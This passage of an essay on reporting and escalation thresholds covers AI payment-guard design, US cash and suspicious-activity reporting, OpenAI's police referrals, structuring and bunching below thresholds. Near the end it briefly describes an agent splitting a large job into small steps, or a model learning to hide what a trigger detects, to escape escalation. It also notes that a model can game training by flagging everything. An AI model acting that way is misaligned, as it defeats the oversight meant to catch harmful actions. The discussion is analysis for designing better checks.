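| The $14,200 payment to a new account | Hold and phone the supplier | Pass to a second reviewer, then refuse |
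| A ransom demand | Hold and contact the directors | Keep holding and contact their deputies |
| Signs that someone is emptying the company's account | Freeze outgoing transfers at once | Keep the freeze and phone the manager on call |

The last case is different because the delay does the harm. If the agent waits 48 minutes for permission to freeze the account, the money may be gone. The company should authorise the freeze in advance and have a person review it immediately afterward. A mistaken freeze holds up honest suppliers for an hour or two, which is much easier to fix than a theft.

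In some emergencies, no available step is reversible. Suppose a supplier will cut off the company's electricity at five o'clock unless it receives an overdue payment, and the request gives a new account number. Paying could send the money to a thief, and waiting could shut down the business. No default is safe, so the company needs someone on call who can phone the supplier and decide before five.

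Fraudsters also know that urgency makes people skip checks. If the agent could send money without review whenever a message described an emergency, fraudsters would soon describe emergencies in their forged invoices. An emergency rule should therefore let the agent stop or freeze things without review, but not make payments.

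## Why too much gets reported

US financial institutions send the government far more reports than investigators open. One reason is that the threshold for reporting cash transactions has stayed the same while prices have risen. Another is that banks report customers they barely suspect, because they fear blame if one of them turns out to be a criminal. The payments company could have both problems, and they need different remedies because a new threshold won't reassure people who expect punishment for every miss.

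### A threshold left to age

In 1972, $10,000 in cash was an unusual sum, worth about $72,880 in 2023 prices. As prices rose, the unchanged threshold caught more and more ordinary business. Institutions filed 12.9 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. GAO calculated that if the threshold had kept up with inflation, they would have filed at least 90% fewer in every year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have cut the 2023 total by 65%. Filings have also grown because software now spots and adds up cash transactions more reliably than tellers did.

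Institutions filed about 167 million currency transaction reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Over that period, law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal, most of those only once. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. Counting those systems as well as the portal, GAO found that agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports in 2023 alone. These counts are rough because they treat every report in a downloaded batch of 5,000 as opened, but miss reports whose details an investigator reads in the list of search results.

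GAO's figures give some support to the argument that an unread report may still matter years later. Agencies opened 5.7% of reports within three years of filing. By the end of 2023, they had opened 7.6% of the 2014 reports, which still left more than 92% unopened after nine years.

Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, disagreed with GAO's suggestion that the threshold could be raised without hurting law enforcement, and said a higher threshold would seriously damage their work. They also reported that about 35 of their cases a year began with a CTR in fiscal years 2020 to 2022, or roughly one for every half a million reports filed. That ratio understates the value of the reports, because investigators mostly use them to add information to cases they have already opened, and few other agencies keep such counts.

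The objection is stronger than the low readership suggests, because the size of a transaction is a poor guide to whether an agency will open the report. In 2023, agencies opened about 3.4% of the reports on sums above $50,000 and 2.2% of those below. More than half of the reports they opened were for $20,000 or less, so a $20,000 threshold would have removed most of the reports they opened as well as most of those they didn't. Agencies could probably have managed without the removed reports, since an estimated 90% told GAO they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently.

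The kind of business is a better guide. Agencies opened 9.8% of recent CTRs from money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, but only 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions. They opened about 1.5% of reports that named a gas station. The IRS investigators, who oppose a higher threshold, support exempting more cash businesses that banks consider low-risk. So do the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations. The payments company could likewise exempt the landlord to whom it pays $12,000 in rent every month. That would remove a useless alert while still flagging a $12,000 payment to a stranger.

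Banks can exempt some customers from these reports, but the large and regional banks that GAO interviewed seldom do. Deciding who qualifies takes more work than filing, and a mistake can put the bank in breach of the rules. Filing is cheap by comparison. FinCEN's estimates imply a cost of about $3.40 per report, although some banks and credit unions put it between $10 and $81. So fear of blame leads to extra reports even when the trigger is a plain fact like the amount of cash.

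For an AI agent, a growing workload will usually matter more than inflation. At 3% inflation, a $10,000 threshold takes about 23 years to lose half its value, but a company can double the number of payments its agent makes within a month. Suppose 60 payments a day exceed $10,000, and the two-stage guard raises its usual 57 alerts on other payments. The reviewers can handle those 117 cases, but if the number of payments doubles under the same rules, they will get 234 cases a day, well over their limit of 150.

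### How fines can make reports useless

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) applies the fable to banks that report suspected money laundering. In the fable, the boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when the wolf does. The model has a single transfer, with a small chance of being money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor it and receive a signal, either high or low, that is usually right. The bank then decides whether to report the transfer. The government knows only whether there is a report, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows. It then chooses how hard to investigate. If the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine, but it pays nothing for reporting an honest customer.

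Suppose 0.2% of transfers are laundering, the same base rate as for the payments agent, and the signal is right 90% of the time. The chance of laundering is then about 1.8% after a high signal and about 0.022% after a low one. The bank never knows for certain, so every customer it doesn't report carries some risk of a fine.

Let *q* be the chance that a transfer is laundering, *I* the chance that the government would find out, *F* the fine, and *c* the cost of filing a report. Staying silent costs the bank *q* × *I* × *F* on average. Once the bank has its signal, it therefore does best to

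report if *q* > *c*/(*I* × *F*).

If a report costs $100 and the government would uncover 10% of unreported laundering, the fine affects the bank's choice like this.

| Fine | Lowest chance of laundering worth reporting | What the bank reports |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | Nothing |
| $1 million | 0.1% | Transfers with a high signal |
| $10 million | 0.01% | Every transfer |

Out of 10,000 transfers, 20 are laundering. With a $1 million fine, the bank files 1,016 reports, 18 of them about real laundering. Investigators who have time to check 100 reports will find about two launderers. With a $10 million fine, the bank reports all 10,000 transfers. This gives investigators no more information about which transfers to check than if the bank had reported none, so they have to choose 100 at random. On average, they find one launderer for every 500 transfers they check.

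This rule has the same form as the cost rule for escalations, except that the bank weighs its own expected fine instead of the harm to society. The bank reports too much when the expected fine is much larger than the harm, and too little when it is much smaller.

The worked example keeps the government's effort fixed, but in Takáts's model the government investigates harder when laundering does more harm. He therefore finds that fines should be lower for more harmful laundering. If the government uncovers 20% of unreported cases instead of 10%, a $5 million fine puts as much pressure on the bank as a $10 million fine did before. Takáts concludes that raising fines under the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, may have been a mistake, though an intuitive one.

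### How well the theory fits

Takáts found that US experience up to 2006 matched the model. Fines for failing to file SARs had grown over the previous ten years, reaching $25 million for Riggs Bank and $50 million for AmSouth Bank, and banks had responded by filing more. Laundering prosecutions had fallen, although estimates of the amount laundered had stayed about the same. Regulators had begun to complain of defensive filing, which means reporting a case mainly to avoid blame for not reporting it. In one well-publicised case, a report wrongly linked Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, to money laundering.

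This is fairly weak evidence for the mechanism. The three trends moved as the model predicts, but prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as investigators moving to terrorism cases after 2001.

More recent figures suggest that SARs still have value, though fines may well have diluted them. From 2019 through 2022, GAO found, agencies opened SARs about structuring more than 450,000 times a year through FinCEN's portal, while institutions reported more than 900,000 instances a year. Those numbers don't give the exact share of reports that agencies read, since an agency can open the same report twice, but the rate is clearly far above that for CTRs. Some officials also told GAO that they more often begin an investigation because of a SAR than a CTR. A SAR includes a written account of what looked suspicious, so investigators have more to go on than the yes-or-no report in the model.

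The model also leaves out the profit a bank may lose by reporting a customer. Suppose a report costs the bank $9,900 in future profit as well as $100 in paperwork. With a $1 million fine, the bank will report only transfers with more than a 10% chance of being laundering, compared with 0.1% before. In the worked example, even a high signal puts the chance below 10%, so the bank reports nothing. The same bank can therefore report too many small customers, who bring in little profit, and too few large ones. Lower fines would reduce defensive reports about small customers but give the bank more reason not to report large ones.

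Takáts proposes lower fines together with a fee for each report. In the example, a $900 fee would restore useful reporting even with a $10 million fine, because it would raise the lowest chance worth reporting from 0.01% to 0.1%. He justifies the fee on the grounds that each report makes the others slightly less useful, an effect banks otherwise ignore. Some fine is still needed, because without one the bank would have no reason to monitor its customers at all. A fee would also worsen underreporting of customers who bring in a lot of money.

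### What US regulators have changed

The October 2025 guidance from NCUA and other federal regulators removes two reasons for banks to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) defensively. It clarifies how the rules treat amounts near $10,000 and confirms that banks don't have to document each decision not to file. The guidance explains existing rules without changing them, so regulators can still penalize a bank for failing to file a required SAR.

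Several proposals from 2026 address the fear of punishment itself. FinCEN and three bank regulators proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation* that the Fed promised to concentrate on systemic flaws instead of isolated ones. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes the proposed distinction between "significant or systemic" failures and "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. In late October, the newsletter still described the rules as proposals.

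In Takáts's terms, these proposals would reduce the expected fine for a single honest miss. Whether banks would then file less depends on how much they trust the distinction, because a compliance officer can't know in advance whether an examiner will consider ten missed transfers isolated.

Changes to the thresholds have been slower. Congress required Treasury to review the CTR threshold by January 2022, but Treasury had still not published its findings in July 2024, when officials blamed competing priorities. The increases Bessent discussed in September 2026 were also still under consideration. According to PYMNTS, he presented them as a way to reduce the burden on community banks. Considering how long a bank has known a customer would resemble the exemptions investigators favour, since it would remove reports about familiar customers first.

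In November 2026, FinCEN and the Fed withdrew a proposal that would have added to the volume of records banks must keep. Banks must keep certain records of transfers of $3,000 or more, and the proposal would have lowered that threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*).

### Blame inside a company that uses AI

The payments company could easily put its own staff in the bank's position. Suppose a security team sets the guard's threshold and has to explain every fraud the guard lets through. The reviewers work for the accounts department, so false alarms don't add to the security team's work. The security team's safest choice is to escalate all 10,000 actions a day.

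The team's record would then look perfect, because the guard would never let a harmful action run without review. But the reviewers would be overloaded, and the accounts department would get the blame for the harmful actions they missed. If the reviewers' attention declined as in Turan's simulation, they would catch about four of the day's 20 harmful actions, compared with 17 under the two-stage guard.

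Training can make a model report too much even when no one is afraid. If developers penalise the model for the harm it lets through but not for false alarms, it can get the best possible score by flagging everything.

An AI guard has an advantage over the bank in Takáts's model because it can pass on a risk score with each case. Reviewers can then start with the highest scores, so many weak alerts do less damage. But this works only if the scores reflect the estimated risk. If managers also blame the security team for every fraud that had a low score, the team will be tempted to raise all the scores, and the reviewers will be back to picking at random.

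### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

AI companies now also decide when to report their users to the police. According to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

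O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. According to the letter, an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. They found a violation of OpenAI's rules but no "credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for a referral. So the automated trigger had worked, and the miss came from either the referral threshold OpenAI had set or how the reviewers applied it.

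O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would have referred the account under the new criteria. The work on the criteria began before the shooting, since O'Leary's letter of February 26 dated it to "several months ago". After the shooting, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return (the suspect had opened a second account), and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

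By April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described a longer review process, in which trained staff examine flagged conversations in context and send a small number for deeper investigation using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the company had made these changes voluntarily and could reverse them, since Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats.

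Almost all the pressure on OpenAI has been about failing to report a threat. In a statement published by the Government of British Columbia (2026), Premier David Eby called the reports about what the company had known "profoundly disturbing". *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the province sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company should have warned the police. No court has tested the claims, and *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company. If the province wins, a missed threat could cost a company a great deal, while a mistaken referral would still mainly harm the user.

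Reporting too much can do serious harm. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case that began when OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI. Police accused him of discussing plans to kill his son, and he spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The published facts don't settle whether the referral saved a child's life or was a false alarm.

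So far there is no good evidence that OpenAI reports too much. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. With hundreds of millions of users, that is about one referral per million users at most, far below the rate of a bank that reports every transfer. But Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters and no count of arrests or charges. Without those figures, we can't tell whether referrals rose after the shooting or how many the police found useful.

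Companies can report in much larger numbers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to a US clearing house in the first half of 2026. Those reports concern a different kind of harm, and software can recognise some of the material by matching it against known images, which it cannot do for a violent intention. If a new legal duty punished only missed threats, companies would have to either risk punishment or send the police many conversations that trained reviewers now dismiss.

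### Making false alarms cost something

The payments company can correct its security team's incentives by charging the team for each escalation. The team will then escalate a payment when the chance of harm, multiplied by the penalty for a miss, exceeds the charge.

| Penalty for a miss | Charge per escalation | Chance of harm above which the team escalates |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0 | Any chance at all |
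| $500 | $5 | 1% |
| $5,000 | $5 | 0.1% |
| $5,000 | $50 | 1% |

If a mistake costs $500 and a review costs $5, a decision is worth reviewing when the chance of a mistake is above 1%. The company can set that threshold with a small penalty for missed mistakes and a small charge for each review, or with a large penalty and a large charge, as long as the charge is 1% of the penalty. But the penalty includes damage to people's careers, which may feel to them like far more than $500. A $5 charge will then be too small to keep them from reporting too much.

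A charge on every escalation also penalizes the team for correct alerts, so the company could refund the charge when an alert proves real. With a $500 penalty and a $5 charge, the refund would lower the threshold only from 1% to about 0.99%, and the team would probably find it fairer. Severe cases, such as the $14,200 transfer to a new account, should carry no charge because the company has already decided that they must wait for approval.

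Charging the team for escalations tempts it to escalate too little. If nobody checks the payments that the guard let through, the team can save money this way and hope that nobody discovers the frauds. The company therefore needs someone outside the team to examine a sample of those payments.

A similar penalty works in training. Trinh and colleagues gave a model 0.3 points for a useful question and deducted 0.1 for a useless one. Leaving aside the reward at the end of the task, the model gains on average by asking whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of being useful. Developers who want fewer interruptions can increase the penalty. With a 0.3-point penalty, the model would gain by asking only if the chance were above 50%.

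### Protecting a reasonable decision not to escalate

Banks' legal protection for filing a SAR doesn't cover an honest decision not to file. The payments company could protect its staff when they reasonably decide not to escalate. For example, it could promise not to blame the security team for a fraud if the guard's score was below the agreed threshold and was reasonable given the information available to the guard.

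It should be easier to judge an AI system than a bank by the information it had at the time. In Takáts's model, nobody can reconstruct later what the bank knew, so the government judges it by how things turned out. A guard can save its input, instructions and score for every payment. After a fraud, the company can check what the guard received and whether the score made sense at the time. The company will still have to resist hindsight, since a new account number looks much more suspicious once the money is gone.

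Such protection for the people who apply a threshold shouldn't extend to the managers who set it, as the Tumbler Ridge case shows. If the reviewers in June 2025 applied OpenAI's threshold correctly, it would be unfair to blame them for the outcome. But OpenAI chose that threshold, and following it doesn't show that it was a good one. The same applies to the payments company. Managers who set thresholds should answer for false alarms as well as misses, or they will lower the threshold after every scandal.

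### Telling the sender what a report was worth

Banks rarely find out whether a report helped anyone. An estimated 13% of the agencies in GAO's survey track how they use currency transaction reports. Of the 23 that described their methods, two recorded outcomes. FinCEN has data on which reports agencies open but doesn't use it to judge how useful the reports are, and GAO recommended that it set goals and measures for this.

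The payments company's reviewers usually learn within days whether an alert was real, so the company could send the security team a monthly count of how many alerts of each kind turned out to be fraud. If alerts about new accounts often prove real and alerts about rent never do, the team can drop the rent alerts. The company can also use the results to tune the guard, and it needs them anyway to refund the charge for alerts that were right.

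Feedback helps people who report because they are unsure what is useful, but it does little for those who report out of fear. A bank that knows 98% of its reports are worthless will still file them if a report costs $100 and failing to report could cost $10 million, so the company has to fix the penalties before it relies on feedback.

Feedback on referrals to the police would have to come from the police, who know whether a warning led to an arrest, a welfare visit or nothing. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. But as Rijo points out, it hasn't listed the measures the report will contain or committed to publishing the number of referrals by country. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals that police considered worth making, which is the precision of OpenAI's trigger.

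## How people and firms stay below reporting thresholds

Bank customers partly control what gets reported, because they can change their transactions. Anyone who knows about the $10,000 threshold can keep a cash deposit below it. Companies can also stay below thresholds based on their size or the size of a deal.

### The rules against splitting cash

The US Code provision that John and Jane broke in FinCEN's leaflet also makes it a crime to attempt structuring, to help someone else do it, or to cause a bank to file a report with an important omission or false statement. Similar bans apply to reports of large cash payments to other businesses and of money carried across the US border. The ten-year maximum sentence applies if the person breaks another US law at the same time, or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

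US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting up transactions to avoid the report is a crime called structuring. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from playing blackjack, and he went to several banks to buy cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. A jury convicted him of structuring, but in 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to show he knew structuring was illegal. Congress responded by removing that requirement. Prosecutors now have to show that a person structured transactions, knew about the reporting rule, and intended to avoid the report. This account of the law comes from *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS.

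The 1987 rule that makes banks add up a day's transactions catches the simplest kind of splitting. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* section, the total covers all of a bank's US branches, and a deposit made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday counts as received on the next business day. So if a shop owner deposits $6,000 on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday, the bank must treat them as a single $11,000 deposit.

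Each bank adds up only its own transactions, so a customer who deposits $9,000 in cash at each of two banks on the same day will not set off a currency transaction report (CTR) at either. This is still structuring if the customer is trying to avoid a report. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) repeats the regulators' definition, which covers cash transactions of any amount, at one or more banks and on one or more days. A bank that suspects structuring may have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), even if no CTR is due.

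Some customers get into more trouble by trying to avoid a routine form. Bank staff told GAO that people who dislike giving personal details sometimes cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones (structuring). The bank may then have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), which contains the customer's personal details anyway. FinCEN reported more than 500,000 SARs about structuring in 2023.

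Law enforcement officials told GAO that criminals know about currency transaction reports (CTRs) and change their behaviour to avoid them, which makes the criminals easier to detect in other ways. A well-known threshold can therefore be useful even when criminals stay below it, provided that another trigger covers the transactions they make instead.

### How common splitting is

Half a million suspicious activity reports (SARs) show how often banks suspect structuring, which may be very different from how often it happens. A good estimate of the true rate would require records of ordinary deposits, which banks don't publish. The best public figures on amounts near $10,000 are in an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), and they come from people the government was already investigating.

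TIGTA examined the evidence behind 235 of these investigations. Investigators had listed cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 in 89% of them and transactions on consecutive days in 86%. They chose the cases because of such patterns, so these percentages can't show how common the patterns are among other customers.

In 37% of the cases, the bank had filed CTRs anyway because several transactions on one day totalled more than $10,000. These customers had failed to avoid a report, generally without knowing it. In 29% of the cases, the customer had also made some transactions above $10,000, which is odd for someone determined to avoid reports.

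### Seizing money that people earned legally

The IRS could seize money on suspicion of structuring even if the owner had not been convicted of a crime. According to the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against such seizures, the agency took more than $242 million in over 2,500 cases between 2005 and 2012. At least a third of the cases were based only on a series of cash transactions below $10,000.

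TIGTA took a random sample of investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main reason for a seizure. It could determine where the money came from in 278 of them. In 252 cases, or 91%, it found no evidence that the money came from a crime or that the owner had used it for one. Most of these owners were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and gas stations.

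The pattern of deposits was a poor trigger for finding other crimes. Only 26 of the 278 cases involved illegal money or other illegal activity, a precision of about 9%. Investigators established tax violations in another 21, which raises the precision to 17%. In the remaining 231 cases, the government kept $17.1 million.

The IRS objected to this way of counting because structuring is illegal even when the money was legally earned. Many owners had probably broken the law as written. In 141 of the 229 interviews that TIGTA reviewed, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some form and admitted to deliberately keeping transactions below $10,000. TIGTA replied that the seizure programme's stated goal was to disrupt criminal enterprises, which few of these cases did. The same trigger can therefore have high or low precision, depending on the harm it is supposed to catch.

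Some owners gave other reasons for keeping transactions small, such as restrictions in an insurance policy, bank fees, personal safety, or advice from a friend or someone at the bank. TIGTA judged that 54 owners had given reasonable explanations that agents could often check, such as an insurance restriction or a need to buy stock. In 43 of those cases, it found no evidence that the agents had considered the explanation.

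Agents conducted 210 of the 229 interviews after the seizure, so judges usually approved a seizure without knowing how the owner explained the deposits. This made mistakes harder to prevent. TIGTA accepted that warning owners beforehand could give them time to move the money. But few owners fought in court to get their money back after a seizure. Only one of the 252 took the case as far as a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

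Agencies also had a financial reason to pursue these cases. State and local police who helped with an investigation could receive up to 80% of the money the government kept. By September 2015, the government had agreed to share $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from seizures over the previous four fiscal years, nearly all of it with state and local agencies. This sharing made a quick seizure more attractive than a long investigation, though it doesn't prove that money influenced which cases agencies chose.

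The owners who attracted public attention included Carole Hinders, who lost $33,000 from her restaurant in Iowa, and Lyndon McLellan, who lost $107,000 from his convenience store in North Carolina. Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* describes how stories like theirs pressured the IRS. In October 2014 the agency said it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The Justice Department adopted similar limits in March 2015. Investigations with such seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015, although they were already declining.

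The IRS later wrote to people who might have a claim to money it had taken before the change. Fort (2018) reported in *Written Testimony of John D, Fort* that 464 petitions were filed in response. The IRS could decide 208 of these itself and granted 174, returning about $9.9 million. The Justice Department had to decide the other 256, and the IRS recommended relief in 194 of them.

Congress made the new policy law in 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the property came from an illegal source or the owner was trying to hide another crime. John and Jane could still go to prison for splitting their transactions, but the IRS could no longer seize their money for that alone.

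### How to measure a pile-up

Investigators look for avoidance in one customer's transactions, while economists check whether too many cases in a large group fall just below a threshold, a pattern they call *bunching*.

Suppose the payments company stops every invoice above $10,000 for review, and some suppliers find out. The company groups a month's invoices into ranges by amount. It then fits a smooth curve to the number of invoices in the ranges well below and well above $10,000, where the rule should make little difference, and uses the curve to estimate how many it would have received in each range without the rule.

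| Invoice amount | Expected without the rule | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| $9,001–$9,500 | 52 | 53 |
| $9,501–$10,000 | 50 | 120 |
| $10,001–$10,500 | 48 | 20 |
| $10,501–$11,000 | 46 | 30 |
| $11,001–$11,500 | 44 | 43 |

The excess just below the threshold is 120 − 50 = 70 invoices. Economists often divide the excess by the expected number to compare thresholds with different amounts of traffic. Here, that gives 70 / 50 = 1.4.

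The two ranges just above the threshold are missing 44 invoices, so suppliers who lowered their prices slightly can't account for all 70 extra invoices just below it. The other 26 could come from 13 invoices of about $19,600, each split into two of about $9,800. But if a supplier split a $14,200 invoice into two of $7,100, neither would be near the threshold, so looking for bunching can miss a lot of splitting.

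The method assumes that people move in only one direction and only from within a limited range, and that the numbers would have followed a smooth curve without the rule. If many suppliers charge exactly $10,000 because it is a round number, the second assumption fails and the estimate will be too high. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) sets out both assumptions in a study of whether money launderers know the amounts that set off banks' internal alerts. ("Smurfing" is another name for structuring.)

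*Discretion at the Margin* (2026) applied this method to public purchasing in Colombia, where officials estimate a contract's value before buying and different rules apply above certain values. It found 49,631 more contracts than expected just below the threshold for small purchases, an excess that made up 86% of contracts in that range. Eighty versions of the calculation gave estimates between about 42,000 and 59,000, so the finding doesn't depend much on how the researchers drew the curve.

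Of those contracts, 12,561 had an estimated value exactly at the threshold, which the law allows. Leaving them out reduced the excess to 37,070. Only about 3,500 contracts were missing above the threshold, so most of the excess probably didn't come from officials trimming contracts that were slightly too large. Officials may have split or cut down much larger contracts, or increased small purchases to the maximum the simpler rules permitted. A preference for round numbers is a less likely explanation, because the threshold differs between public bodies and from year to year.

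### Companies that limit their public float

US public companies have to follow additional rules once their *public float*, the market value of the shares held by outsiders, passes certain levels, including $75 million and $700 million (brief for the Cato Institute, 2022). A company can't set its share price, but it can partly control its float, for example by borrowing money instead of selling new shares.

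Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, found significant bunching below three such thresholds. According to Columbia Business School, they compared company sizes with those in the years before each rule. This helps to rule out a preference for round numbers as the cause, because companies that liked to be worth a little under $75 million would have bunched there before the rule as well.

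The size of the pile-up can also help estimate what a rule costs. A company will hold down its float only if doing so costs less than following the rule, so if companies that would otherwise be far above the threshold stay below it, the rule must be expensive. Ewens and colleagues estimated that each of the three rules cost companies near the threshold 1.2–1.8% of their market value, and that total costs for the median US public company came to 4.3% of its market value.

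This calculation depends on how easily companies can stay below the threshold. If half of those that want to stay below it can't, fewer will cluster just under it, and the rule will look cheaper than it is. Ewens and colleagues estimated 4.3% after allowing for this difficulty, and at least 2.3% without that allowance.

Dharmapala (2016) studied the $75 million threshold above which the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 led to outside audits of companies' internal controls (safeguards against accounting errors and fraud). There was no detectable bunching of companies just below the threshold from 1993 to 2002. Modest bunching appeared after the law passed but had almost disappeared by 2010–2015. Dharmapala saw this as a reason to doubt that the rules were as burdensome as many people claimed.

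These results are hard to compare because a small amount of bunching below a threshold can mean either that the rule is inexpensive to follow or that companies find it hard to avoid. But the bunching began only after the law passed, which suggests that companies were responding to it.

Companies might also avoid an audit because of what it could reveal. Insiders who use their control of a company to enrich themselves would have a reason to keep it below $75 million even if the audit were free. Dharmapala considered this possibility and found that the results held up. The motive matters when designing a review, because companies just below the threshold may be no worse than the rest if they are avoiding the expense, but if they have something to hide, the review will miss the cases that are most important to catch.

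### When a review no longer applies

Merger review is closer to an escalation than a CTR is, because the companies have to wait. The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large enough merger to notify the US antitrust agencies and then hold off, usually for up to 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. Smaller mergers are exempt from notification but can still be illegal.

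An amendment that took effect in 2001 raised the minimum deal size for notification from $15 million to $50 million, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. Many deals that would have required notice the year before no longer did. The merger threshold now rises every year, unlike the CTR threshold, which inflation has eroded. The vast majority of mergers and acquisitions now go without antitrust review, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021).

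*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used the amendment to study what companies do when a review is removed. It compared changes among newly exempt deals with changes among deals whose treatment stayed the same. This removes influences that affected both groups equally, such as a booming stock market. For example, if mergers between competitors had risen by 40% in the exempt group and 10% in the other, the extra 30 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the amendment's effect.

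Antitrust investigations of newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. The review had apparently deterred companies from proposing many such mergers.

Review can deter harmful deals, so it is hard to judge a review by the cases that reach it. Before 2001, companies may have proposed few harmful deals worth $15 million to $50 million because they expected someone to look at them. An official who saw few such deals might have concluded that it was safe to stop reviewing deals of that size.

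Stapp (2019) objected to the study in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, arguing that more mergers between competitors don't necessarily mean higher prices or worse service. Some small competitors may have merged to cut costs, and the review may have discouraged harmless deals as well as harmful ones.

Later work on US dialysis clinics provides some of the missing evidence. Dialysis mergers exempt from notification almost completely escaped enforcement, and they reduced local competition and lowered the quality of care. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that requiring notice of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. The case for reviewing mergers may be unusually strong in dialysis, since patients need frequent treatment and can't easily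 travel to a distant clinic.

Share prices provide weaker evidence. *Stealth mergers and investment outcomes* found that when companies made acquisitions too small to require notice, their shares and their competitors' shares did better than after other mergers. If a merger only made a company more efficient, its competitors would usually suffer, so their gains suggest investors expected less competition. But investors may also have expected the competitors to receive takeover offers next.

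### When to expect avoidance

In each of these cases, people knew where the threshold was, had a reason to stay below it, and had some control over the measured amount. Their response seems to depend on how strong that reason is and how much control they have. A small-business owner can change a cash deposit in seconds, while a public company has to make financing decisions months ahead and may still cross the threshold if its share price rises.

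People who know about a threshold don't always avoid it. *Adults in the room?* (2023) examined a rule that exempted small firms from audits, mainly if their revenue was below a set level. Firms could have saved money by reporting slightly less revenue, but they didn't visibly cluster below the threshold. Perhaps an audit cost too little to justify turning away customers or falsifying the accounts, or perhaps some firms wanted an audit to reassure their banks.

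| What the threshold measures | Consequence of crossing it | Control over the amount | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposited or withdrawn in a day | A report to the government | High | Over 500,000 SARs about structuring in 2023 |
| Value of a Colombian public contract | Different purchasing rules | High | A very large pile-up |
| A US company's public float | Extra disclosure and audits | Partial | Bunching that varied by rule and period |
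| Size of a US merger | Notice and a waiting period | Partial | More mergers between competitors after the threshold rose |
| A small firm's revenue | An audit | Partial | No visible pile-up |

A pile-up can also have causes unrelated to the rule. Prices are often round numbers, and sellers often charge $9,999 because it looks cheaper than $10,000. A shop owner whose insurance covers only $10,000 in cash may deposit money before reaching that amount. If invoices also pile up around $5,000 or $15,000, where no rule applies, the threshold probably isn't the main cause. Moving the threshold is a better test, because a pile-up caused by the rule should move with it.

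Even a clear excess of cases just below a threshold doesn't show which ones were meant to avoid the rule. In the invoice example, 50 of the 120 invoices just below $10,000 would have been there without the rule. In Colombia, about 8,000 of the contracts just below the small-purchase threshold would have been there anyway. An official who treated every contract just below the threshold as an attempt to avoid the rules would repeat the IRS's mistake with people who had ordinary reasons for making small deposits.

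## Making AI escalation rules harder to avoid

People sometimes split deposits or hold down a company's size to avoid a rule, but an escalation trigger can fail without any such effort. Users tired of prompts may switch it off, an agent may do a large job in steps that each look small, or a model may learn in training not to show the sign that the trigger detects.

### Triggers that users switch off

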